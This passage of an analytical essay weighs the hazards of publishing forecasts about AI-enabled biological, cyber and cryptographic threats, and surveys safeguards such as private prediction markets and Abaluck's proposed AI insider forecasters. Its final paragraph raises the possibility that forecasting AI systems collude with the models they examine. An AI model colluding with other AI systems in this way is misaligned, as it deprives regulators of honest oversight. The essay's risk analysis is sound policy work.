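| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The last row combines three safeguards: AI companies keep the weights of their best models private, they protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and the law requires companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. In the experts' view, these safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk ((1.25 − 0.4)/(1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89).

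An attacker learns very little from the overall figure of 0.3%, because it covers every group and every method and doesn't show whether a particular attacker would succeed. In their later survey, Parry and colleagues asked a similar question that explicitly included laboratory accidents. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Such a number is more useful to a health ministry. A 0.3% annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths means an average of at least 300 deaths a year, which the ministry can compare with other risks when it sets a budget.

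The conditional figures are more informative because they point to a bottleneck. The estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI becomes good at troubleshooting, so a reader can infer that experts think failed experiments stop most would-be attackers. She might then stop collecting scientific papers and start looking for practical help. She can similarly learn from the last two rows of the table which barriers experts consider important. But legislators need the same figures to decide which barriers to build, and an organiser cannot publish them for legislators alone.

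Such figures can also mislead attackers. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's model o3 had already done so by April 2025. If passing the test raised the risk fivefold, forecasters who knew about o3 should have moved their estimates towards 1.5%. Some months later, Parry and colleagues' panel gave a median of only 0.3%, and lowered it to 0.2% after seeing the trial results, even though their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is rough because the two panels contained different people, but it suggests that the original panel overrated the test's importance, as would an attacker who relied on its figures.

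The 0.2% figure is not a settled new consensus. Of the 65 people who answered both of Parry and colleagues' surveys, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When the researchers asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate rose to 0.7%.

Written reasons are riskier than any of these numbers, because an expert defending an estimate of 1.5% might explain which step beginners fail at and how a chatbot could get them past it. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers of the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk kept questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main contest because they feared that discussion and written reasons would create information hazards. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys, with numbers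 only. As a result, forecasters couldn't correct each other's mistakes, and readers cannot tell whether a number came from a good argument or a guess.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary memo on the 2025 study, gives group medians and charts without anyone's reasoning. It does not describe how the organisers dealt with hazardous detail. The numbers are probably safe to publish on their own. The memo also names the troubleshooting test and the safeguards, but AI companies and biosecurity researchers discuss all of these openly.

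### A daily forecast of cyberattacks

Software security is a better place to look for effects on attackers, because attackers are numerous there and sensors record what they do. Since 2021 FIRST, an international association of security teams, has published the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives the probability that someone will try to exploit a given software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the scores cover every flaw in the main public catalogue, change daily and are free to download, so attackers can download them too.

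*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. The model uses 1,477 features of each flaw, such as its age, who makes the software, how often people mention it on Twitter and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. It combines them using a long series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. The researchers trained and tested the model on records from sensors around the world, which had detected attempts to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 flaws in the catalogue, or 6.4%.

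Because the scores are probabilities, a security team can combine them. If a server has 50 flaws that each score 2%, and attackers choose among them independently, the chance that somebody tries to exploit at least one within 30 days is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Defenders need a forecast like this because they can't fix everything. Jacobs and colleagues cite research that found the typical company repaired only about 15.5% of its open flaws each month. Many security teams choose which flaws to fix by severity, scored on a standard scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how some alternatives would have performed in December 2022.

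| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS score of 8.8% or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| The US government's list of flaws that attackers have already used | 0.5% | 5.9% |

With EPSS, defenders could therefore get the same coverage for an eighth of the work. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the latest version, released in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws and is 23% better than the previous version at identifying the ones attackers use. Empirical Security runs the model, so it has an interest in reporting good results. In *Empirical Foundation*, the company counts more than 100 vendors that use its models, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, shows the EPSS score beside each flaw in its security database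 (GitHub, 2024).

Jacobs and colleagues found that published exploit code contributes more to a high score than any other kind of evidence. Attackers who might use the same table to choose targets would therefore tend to find tools that are already public, and competent attackers will have found those without help. FIRST also leaves recent attacks out of its daily calculation, partly because the scores would otherwise reveal information that its commercial partners sell. The comparison *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST does not release the underlying data or source code either.

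Low scores might be more useful to attackers than high ones, because companies may stop repairing flaws that score 1% and a clever attacker could specialise in those. Jacobs and colleagues raise this possibility and say they know of no evidence that it has happened. This is mildly reassuring, but they were building a forecasting model and did not set out to study attackers' motives. They also found that the scores closely matched the actual frequency of attacks, which would not have happened if many attackers had suddenly switched to low-scoring flaws. A gradual switch would be harder to notice, because each new version of the model learns from more recent attacks.

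### Attacks and repairs after disclosure

Reports that disclose a flaw often include technical information about how to exploit it, which an EPSS score does not. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) describes a long dispute in which some experts want full and immediate disclosure, even before a patch is ready. Such disclosure should affect attackers more than any forecast does, so its effect gives a rough upper limit on what a probability alone might do.

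Full disclosure of a flaw speeds attackers up. A seminar page at Temple University summarises a study in which attacks began sooner after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The total volume of attacks did not change, because attackers also lost interest in the flaw sooner.

The contrast between secret and public flaws is much starker. Researchers traced 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure and found that the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times afterwards. But secrecy hadn't protected the early victims, since a typical attack had gone on for 312 days before disclosure. Secrecy mostly held back attackers who would otherwise have copied the method.

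Faster attacks matter less when defenders can repair the flaw. A company that fixed 15.5% of its remaining flaws each month would fix half of them in about four months if it treated them all alike. Some repairs in biology take years, so the comparison with software fails on this point. In a hypothetical case, publishing a weakness triples the monthly chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.3%, but also gets the weakness repaired sooner.

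| | Secret | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Software: time to repair | 12 months | 3 months |
| Software: total chance of an attack before repair | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Biology: time to repair | 10 years | 5 years |
| Biology: total chance of an attack before repair | 11% | 16% |

In both cases, publication helps only if it speeds up repairs by more than it speeds up attacks. Publication does not meet that condition in the biological figures, even though it saves five years. The unchanged total in the disclosure study is therefore not reassuring for biology, where an attacker who starts earlier may still have years before anyone repairs the weakness.

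Some biological weaknesses can be repaired much faster than others. Designing a vaccine, making enough of it and persuading people to take it can take years, and nobody can patch the human immune system. But an AI company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts within days, and a DNA supplier can change its screening rules within months. Most of the safeguards in the 2025 study can be changed this quickly. But a company that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so a forecast that draws attention to what the model can do may help attackers for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

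Software forecasters also find out within a month whether they were right, and they have a stream of 6.4 million observations to check. If attackers began reading epidemic forecasts and acting on them, the forecasters would have no such stream to help them notice the change.

Neither the Kabul computer nor the software research is direct evidence about forecasts of AI capabilities. Al-Zawahiri was responding to public warnings and a book, and the software studies tracked flaws that technicians had already described. Better evidence would be notes or a chatbot conversation in which a plotter gives a forecast as the reason for choosing a method. AI companies are best placed to look for this evidence, since anyone who comes to believe that a model can help with a weapon will probably ask the model. A rise in suspicious requests after a widely reported forecast would be harder to interpret, because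 such forecasts often make the news just as a more capable model comes out.

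## What rivals learn from hearing that something is possible

Rivals who already want a dangerous capability may still doubt that anyone can achieve it. Proof of feasibility is knowledge that something can be done, without knowledge of how to do it. It matters most to skilled people who are already searching, or who searched and gave up, because they learn from it that a search can succeed.

### Halfway to the answer

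The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the most important fact anyone could make public about atomic explosives was that they existed. He thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to finding it.

Captured German physicists had given a good example five years earlier. On 6 August 1945, at the English country house where the British were holding them, they heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Hidden microphones recorded one of them, Werner Heisenberg, doubting the news. Eight days later he gave the others a roughly correct lecture on how such a bomb could work. He had spent much of the war on related research, so he could use the news in a way few other people could.

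The usual reply to Wiener is that someone who knew the bomb existed still had most of the work to do. Heisenberg had only worked out some physics. The Soviet Union had the same news and stolen American designs, but it still needed four years and an enormous industrial effort before it tested a bomb in August 1949.

A rough calculation shows why news that something is possible can draw in skilled teams but not novices. Suppose a search costs $2 million a year, success is worth $20 million, and a skilled team has a 20% chance of success each year if the thing is possible at all. A team certain that it was possible would expect to gain 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million a year, twice the cost, so the search is worthwhile only if the team puts the chance that it is possible above 50%. A team that puts the chance at 30% stays out until it hears that somebody has succeeded. Novices with a one-in-a-thousand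 chance of success each year would expect to gain only $20,000 a year even if they were certain it was possible, so the news doesn't change their decision.

The news also keeps a team from giving up. A team that starts out 80% confident that the thing is possible, or at odds of 4 to 1, should stop after seven years of failure, because its odds have fallen to 4 × 0.8⁷, or about 0.84 to 1. A team that knows the thing is possible doesn't have this reason to stop, but its chance of success is still 20% each year, so it needs five years on average. In this example, Wiener's 50% is much too high.

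### The encryption warnings of 2026

In late 2026, the US government gave rivals of the leading American AI companies proof of feasibility, but rumours came first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that in the last full week of November people speculated that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. If the answer is yes, that could threaten much of modern encryption. On 26 November a cryptocurrency site published an AI-written story, *AI Labs Hold Cryptography Breakthroughs, Aaronson Warns* (Basis Desk, 2026). It is poor evidence of what Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist in its headline, had said, but it shows that the idea was circulating six days before officials confirmed anything.

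A rival could infer little from the rumours, which might have spread whether or not anyone had found a weakness. The rival already had better evidence from July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks found with an AI model. One significantly weakened a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, but they showed that AI could find flaws in the mathematics of encryption as well as in the software.

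On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was impractical. In a post reproduced in Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Wired contrasted this research with the "doomsday rumors" and said it did not appear to affect widely used encryption. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the rumours were about this attack and that the scare was over.

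Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for protecting the US government's most sensitive networks, told the operators of those networks to speed up the switch to post-quantum encryption. The instruction alone would have revealed little, because a presidential order in June had already called for a faster switch and, as Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the agency had a deadline coming up on 1 January. But in explaining the hurry, the NSA attributed the new discoveries to AI companies and said that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

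A rival who read that sentence learned that AI companies had successfully carried out a search of this kind and that the results affected real systems. The sentence came from an agency that had seen the evidence.

The public had a harder time working out how worried to be. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat in its notice, but said in a joint statement with two other government bodies the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true, because the NSA also warned that adversaries were storing encrypted messages to read later, and a slow or expensive attack could threaten those old secrets long before it threatened bank accounts.

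That night eight large technology companies publicly backed the government's advice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and called the news "a big deal". He told readers to assume that the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of older public-key encryption. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Prince also suggested, in a post he later deleted, that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

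A rival would have taken Prince's posts more seriously than the rumours because Prince had been present, or at least on the call. But it was unclear whether he deleted the post because it revealed too much, was wrong, or was frightening people.

By Friday an outsider had used official advice and other public clues to infer that the likely answer was a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, noticed that the NSA still recommended certain older methods to operators who could not switch at once, and reasoned that those methods must still be sound. He also suspected that the NSA had known about the weakness for a decade, but this is speculation. His method is hard to guard against because attackers can use advice about what is still safe to infer what may not be.

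On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI came forward with a joint statement confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name any algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

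The dates would help a rival estimate how long its own search might take. The word "separately" in the statement would help it estimate its chance of success. Two companies working independently would both find a weakness 1% of the time if a model of this quality gave each a 10% chance, and 49% of the time if it gave each a 70% chance. A rival who thought that only these two had looked, and that neither had helped the other, should therefore become much more confident that a comparable model would be enough.

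Later press accounts complicate that inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported on 8 December that Anthropic had found the weakness in October and that OpenAI had reproduced much of the result in November. TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞*, a Chinese news item, attributes this account to unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times, and adds that the companies did not address it directly. Neither report says whether OpenAI knew of Anthropic's success when it began. If it did, a skilled rival went from hearing that something was possible to doing much of it in about a month, which would strongly support Wiener. Otherwise, the case shows only that two companies with similar models made similar discoveries.

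### Reading the market's reaction

Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that a payment comes from the coins' owner, so its price moved almost as if traders were betting on the undisclosed weakness itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reported that the price fell by nearly 14% on Thursday 3 December, to its lowest level since August 2024, before recovering to $52,838, down 10.6%. Sabin puts the loss across all cryptocurrencies at about $200 billion in 24 hours.

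If a practical break would make bitcoin worthless, and nothing else had changed, a 10.6% fall would mean that traders had raised their estimate of the chance of a break by at most 11 percentage points. Even that probably overstates the change, since some people sell only because they expect others to panic.

Trading Economics, a data company quoted in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026), also blamed October's $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance, uncertainty about US regulation and the prospect of tighter monetary policy. By Sabin's count, bitcoin had fallen more than 40% since 4 September. It stood at about $43,300 just before Saturday's joint statement, which implies a price of at least $72,000 in early September. It was still at about $59,000 before Thursday's slump, so nearly half of the three-month fall came before then. The fall also began before Anthropic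 is reported to have found anything.

Shares in cybersecurity companies rose on the same news, according to MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech warns* (2026). This rise is even weaker evidence of a flaw in the encryption, because businesses that replace their encryption will pay for help whether or not an attack ever works.

Researchers at two companies, government officials and at least one outside executive knew something before the public did. There is no documented case of any of them trading on it, and no reliable report of prediction-market prices moving before the warnings. The Binance theft and interest rates explain so much of bitcoin's long decline that it is not evidence of a leak.

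### Whether secrecy protected anyone

The companies' silence about their methods probably protected the public. A rival that knew a weakness existed still had to find it, much as the Soviet Union still had to build its factories. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, starting with the most critical systems. If a rival needs a year to repeat the discovery, that schedule is fast enough for the two companies, but a hospital or small bank that has yet to start may not finish in time.

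The case against secrecy is that rivals would make the same discoveries anyway. The joint statement points out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy only delays rivals, and defenders can use the delay only if they know about the danger. The NSA had to give some reason for the rush, and any honest reason would have revealed to rivals that the discoveries existed.

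Withholding the weak algorithm's name did little harm to operators who could switch to the post-quantum standards, because those standards replace both RSA and elliptic-curve methods. Operators who couldn't switch yet had to rely on the same hints that Wang used.

Secrecy also contributed to a false alarm. Sabin argues that executives and influencers filled in the missing details with their own alarming interpretations, and that people may not believe the next warning. By Saturday a US official had told Caputo and colleagues that nobody needed to hoard food.

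If the companies had issued Saturday's statement on Wednesday, it might not have prevented the panic, which came even though three government bodies had said on Wednesday that there was no immediate and widespread threat. An earlier statement would have given reporters something better to quote than Prince's posts, and it contained little that would help an attacker, apart from the word "separately". But it did little for bitcoin when it was released on Saturday. According to The Rupture Brief, the price rose about 3% to nearly $44,700, then lost that gain by mid-afternoon. Naming the algorithm could have reassured people who relied on RSA, but if the press accounts are right, it would also have confirmed the bitcoin traders' fears.

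### Two ways to disclose faster progress

An AI company could face a similar choice about evidence that its research is speeding up. Faster research could lead to dangerous capabilities sooner, and news of it could persuade rivals to invest in the same methods.

Suppose a developer lets an outside evaluator examine its internal data. The evaluator concludes that the developer's models are improving much faster than before, mainly because AI now helps with the research. The developer allows the evaluator to publish this conclusion but redacts the best evidence for it, which might help competitors speed up too.

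By Wiener's standard, the most important fact has still come out. A rival now knows, from an evaluator who saw the evidence, that AI can greatly speed up the development of AI. The redactions may even make the claim more convincing, since they suggest there is something worth copying. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

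Now suppose a second developer publishes the evidence itself, its models' results on one internal test over several years. The results improve slowly at first and then much faster.

Neither developer has explained how to achieve the faster progress, but rivals can learn more from the second one's record because it shows roughly when the trend changed. They can then look for papers, new staff or new hardware from the months before.

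The second developer's openness benefits readers because anyone can calculate the trend from its figures, whereas readers of the evaluator's report have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see. They also can't tell how much the redactions protect the public and how much they protect the first developer's lead over competitors. The second developer may also have commercial motives for publishing, since a record of rapid progress appeals to investors.

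How much either disclosure helps rivals depends on what they already know. A leading company whose own research had accelerated in the same way would learn little. A company that had invested in larger computers and doubted that AI could do useful research would learn much more.

### When a probability is enough

A rival would learn far less from most forecasts than from either of these disclosures. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's model can already do something dangerous, and then sees a published forecast of more than 90%. How far the rival should revise its estimate depends on how likely the forecasters were to give such a high figure if the model had the capability, and how likely they were to give it if the model didn't. The table uses invented figures for three kinds of forecaster.

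| Who gives the forecast | Chance of a forecast above 90% if the model can do it | Chance if it can't | Rival's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders working from public papers | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| An anonymous trader who may be an insider | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| The developer's own testers | 60% | 1% | 87% |

The skilled team in the earlier example needed to be more than 50% confident before a search was worthwhile, so only the testers' forecast would persuade it to start. A high probability from people known to have inside access can therefore amount to proof of feasibility, even if they give no reasons or technical details.

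Rivals learn almost no private information from the Metaculus forecasts of when companies will report reaching their danger levels, because nothing suggests that the volunteers who made them have seen any test results. The same applies to FutureSearch's 78% forecast, which came from public documents that a rival could also read. A market price is harder to judge because it may reflect an insider's knowledge without any sign that it does. The price becomes much more informative if somebody identifies the buyer as one of the developer's engineers.

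How much a rival learns depends on the forecast question as well as the source. If the testers gave a 95% chance that their company would announce a crossing by 30 June, a rival would have to consider that the announcement might be only a precaution. The rival would have little reason to doubt the capability if the testers instead gave a 95% chance that the model could already do the work. A 2% forecast from the same testers would also be useful, because the rival could save its $2 million and wait.

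## How to decide what to ask, who may trade and what to publish

Suppose publishing a forecast draws attackers' attention and raises the number of attempted attacks by a fraction a. Suppose it also leads people to prepare, which cuts the expected damage from each attempt by a fraction d. Total expected damage is then (1 + a)(1 − d) times what it would have been, so publication reduces it only if a is less than d/(1 − d). For example, if preparation cuts the expected damage per attempt by 3%, publication increases the total if attempts rise by more than about 3.1%.

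The two percentages are nearly equal when both are small, but the gap widens as they grow. If preparation halves the damage, attempts can double before publication becomes harmful. If attempts triple, as in the earlier comparison of software and biology, preparation must remove more than two-thirds of the damage.

### What the break-even rule leaves out

Nobody knows precisely how much a forecast will increase attempted attacks (a) or how much preparation will reduce the damage (d). If the two are independent, the organiser should use their averages, which can differ greatly from the most likely values. For example, if a forecast has a 95% chance of having no effect on attackers and a 5% chance of doubling their attempts, the average increase is 5%. If preparation cuts damage by only 3%, publishing the forecast would raise expected damage, even though the most likely increase in attempts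 is zero.

The rule also gives every attempt the same weight. A 10% rise in attempts might add only 1% to the expected damage if the forecast attracts mostly incompetent people. But if it leads one skilled group to switch from bombs to a more dangerous method, the danger rises even though the number of attempts stays the same. An organiser should therefore weight each attempt by its expected damage.

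Accountability can reduce risk because a developer that expects awkward questions about a forecast might add safeguards to its model before anyone attempts an attack. If preparation cuts damage by 3% and these safeguards cut the remaining damage by 2%, attempts could rise by about 5.2% before publication did more harm than good. The formula gives no weight to the value people may place on knowing what a company is doing near them, even if the knowledge saves no lives.

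Finally, publishing a forecast may help some people and harm others. Suppose attacks would kill 1,000 people in countries that can prepare and 100 in countries that can't. Publication raises attempts everywhere by 3%, and preparation cuts deaths by 4% in the countries capable of it. About 11 fewer people die in the first group of countries and three more die in the second. Total deaths fall, but the three extra deaths occur in countries that had no say in the decision and could not use the warning.

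### When the most optimistic platform decides

Even an organiser who applies the rule carefully may find that another platform has already posted the question. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but they judge the action's value imperfectly. If each follows her own judgement, somebody will act more often than is good for the group, because only one person needs to overestimate the benefits.

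Suppose ten platforms consider a question that would do slightly more harm than good, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one posts the question is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Real platforms also earn fees from trading, which gives them a financial reason to overestimate a question's benefits.

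Bostrom and his colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. The platforms could, for example, discuss the question together or accept a majority vote. If six of the ten had to agree, they would post the harmful question only about 0.2% of the time. If each platform had an 84% chance of recognising a helpful question, at least six would approve it about 99% of the time. Letting any platform veto a question would be much worse, since all ten would approve the helpful question only 17% of the time.

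The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support the principle, and Bostrom and his colleagues concede this. Many whistleblowers and dissidents acted without their colleagues' consent, and people were later glad they did. That is a good reason to protect an employee who reports a hidden danger, but a weaker reason to let every platform post what it likes, because a platform seldom loses anything important by waiting a week to consult others.

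A platform that consults nine competitors about a hazardous question has already spread it to them. A confidential reviewer whom all the platforms trust would reduce that risk. The tenth platform to post a question may do no harm, because the other nine have already posted it. But if all ten decide in advance that they can post it because others will anyway, at least one will certainly do so.

### Matching the safeguard to the harm

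An organiser can often make a question safer without dropping it. The safeguards below reduce different harms, so an organiser worried about insiders needs different ones from an organiser worried about giving attackers ideas.

| Safeguard | Harm it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Broader wording | Attention hazard and proof of feasibility | Defenders get a less specific warning |
| Delayed results | Leakage | The warning may come too late |
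| Rounded results | Leakage | Readers miss changes in small risks |
| Withheld reasons | Attention hazard | Nobody can check the reasoning |
| Vetted forecasters | Hazardous details in discussion | Fewer points of view |
| Scoring without money | Moral hazard and leakage | Less reward for research |
| Position limits | Moral hazard and leakage | Less reward for research |
| Bans on staff trading | Leakage and moral hazard | The price loses honest expert opinions |

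Broader wording also reduces what an insider can earn from a secret. Suppose the example contract paid if any of five developers announced a crossing, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so. The contract would start at about $0.41. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = $10,000, an insider who knew that her company would announce a crossing could earn about $8,900, compared with $23,000 on the original contract. If her purchases pushed the price close to $1, a rival should raise its estimate of the chance that her company will make the announcement from 10% to only about 24%. But a DNA supplier would not know which developer's customers to watch more closely.

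Delaying publication works well when secrets are short-lived. If staff learn a test result two weeks before it is announced, a tournament that publishes once a quarter has about a 15% chance of publishing in those two weeks. But quarterly publication would have been a poor way to warn people about Covid-19 in February 2020. A live market can't delay publication, because traders need to see the current price.

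Rounding can remove the most useful information from a forecast of a rare disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% for the annual risk of an epidemic both become zero when rounded to the nearest ten percentage points. Unequal bands, such as 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 50%, would distinguish the two estimates. But these bands would also hide a rise in the example contract from $0.12 to $0.46, since both prices fall in the 10% to 50% band. Hiding the rise helps if it would leak hazardous information, but does harm if people need it as a warning.

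Vetting forecasters can backfire if the organiser then publishes their forecasts. Vetted forecasters can discuss dangerous details in private and correct each other's mistakes, and this solves the main problem with withholding reasons. But rivals will believe a probability more readily if it comes from people who have seen the evidence, so organisers who recruit people with access to secret information should publish less.

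Position limits cap the number of contracts one trader can hold, which reduces insiders' profits more than researchers'. With a limit of 1,000 contracts and b = $10,000, the insider's profit on the example contract falls to $895, and the expected profit of the researcher who believes the chance is 30% falls to $195. The insider then earns less than five times as much as the researcher, instead of fifteen times. The attacker who needed to make more than $405,000 from a hospital attack could earn at most about $980.

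The same limit slows leakage, because one trader can push the price only from $0.10 to about $0.11. But raising the price to $0.30 takes 14 traders who agree with the researcher, and an obscure contract may not attract that many. The limit also requires identity checks, because it is useless if one person can open 50 accounts.

US exchanges have begun to tighten those checks. In June 2026 Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify their employment, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a final rule that also requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, as part of a reporting system that starts on 29 January 2027. Both measures make bans on staff trading easier to enforce.

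### Markets that hide individual trades

A market could also publish prices that reveal very little about any one trade. Computer scientists measure this kind of secrecy with differential privacy. A published result is ε-differentially private if changing one person's input multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Organisers usually achieve this by adding random noise.

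If ε is 0.1, an observer who sees the published prices can change her odds about any one trade by a factor of at most about 1.105. If she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain tester has bought the example contract, no price movement should raise her estimate above about 11%.

Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, found that private betting works when it is one-off and everyone submits a probability and a stake at the same time. Their mechanisms reward honest forecasts and break even on average. However, the more privacy they provide, the less each person's payment can depend on her own forecast, so she has less reason to work on it.

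They also proved that privacy is much harder to achieve in a continuous market. Under general conditions, an automated market maker of the kind Hanson designed cannot both limit its losses and keep trades private, unless the privacy guarantee weakens extremely quickly as the number of trades grows. This is partly because whenever random noise moves the price away from traders' best estimate, somebody can profit at the sponsor's expense by moving it back. With enough trades, the sponsor's losses can exceed any limit.

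Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, avoided this limit by charging a fee on each trade. The fee stops traders from profiting from small amounts of noise and helps to pay for larger amounts. The market also starts shallow and deepens as more people take part. However, the fee makes the price less precise. If it is two cents per contract, a trader who believes the chance is 10% has no reason to trade while the price is between $0.08 and $0.12. This would matter little in the example contract, but it would make a contract on an event with a 1% chance useless.

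This kind of privacy protects a secret better when one person knows it than when many people do. If 20 employees each place one trade and ε is 0.1, their trades together can multiply an observer's odds by up to e², or about 7.4, which is enough to raise an estimate from 10% to 45%. An insider who splits her order into 20 trades loses protection in the same way if the guarantee covers only single trades. But the price has to respond to informed traders when there are enough of them, or it would be worthless as a forecast. The exchange can still keep complete records for investigators.

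### Forecasts that stay inside government

Governments can avoid most of these problems by keeping the questions and answers secret. In 2010 US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified networks, where analysts traded for points instead of money. In 2020 Britain's Cabinet Office started Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for officials. Participants can discuss classified evidence and make forecasts that terrorists cannot read.

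It is harder to tell whether such forecasts are accurate. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that the American market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. The psychologist David Mandel replied that it was too soon to tell. Most of the reports gave no probabilities, so other analysts had to infer the probabilities their writers had in mind, and may have introduced errors. Outsiders cannot settle the question by checking the forecasts. Secrecy also makes it easy for a minister to ignore a warning, because nobody can later point to it.

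*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) suggests a system that would force governments to respond to forecasts. A public agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems out of leading AI models and let them read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each system would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. If the probability rose above a set level, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development until the forecast fell. Abaluck leaves the exact level for later study, but says a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would require immediate action.

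The questions would be as exact as those on Kalshi or Polymarket. In one of his examples, OpenAI makes a model called GPT-7 generally available before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. Forecasters then estimate the chance that, by 1 June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. Putting this question on a public market would be hazardous because it combines a method with the safeguards against it.

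Abaluck would run the forecasting systems on secure computers with no outward network connection and release only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for regulators. This would keep developers from seeing each other's code, but a spy could steal the whole industry's secrets from one place, a far larger leak than a market price could cause.

Accuracy is another obstacle. Abaluck reports that the best AI models are now about as accurate as the median member of the public on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, but still less accurate than superforecasters. The comparison is indirect because people answered the test's questions only in July 2024, so he used two older models to link their scores to those of newer models. AI forecasters with inside information might do much better than the public or superforecasters. He therefore wants to test them first on frequent events, such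 as release dates and the scores of unreleased models, and to rely partly on superforecasters until AI forecasters are as accurate.

Those tests would show whether the systems can predict ordinary events, but predicting release dates well is limited evidence that they can predict epidemics. The most important forecasts would also be the hardest to score. If regulators pause GPT-7 because the forecast is high, the model won't be released and nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

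Abaluck also worries that the forecasting systems might collude with the models they examine. To prevent this, he would use forecasting models from different sources and hide their identity from the developers. Developers might conceal evidence to avoid a pause, so he proposes audits and penalties that include criminal charges.

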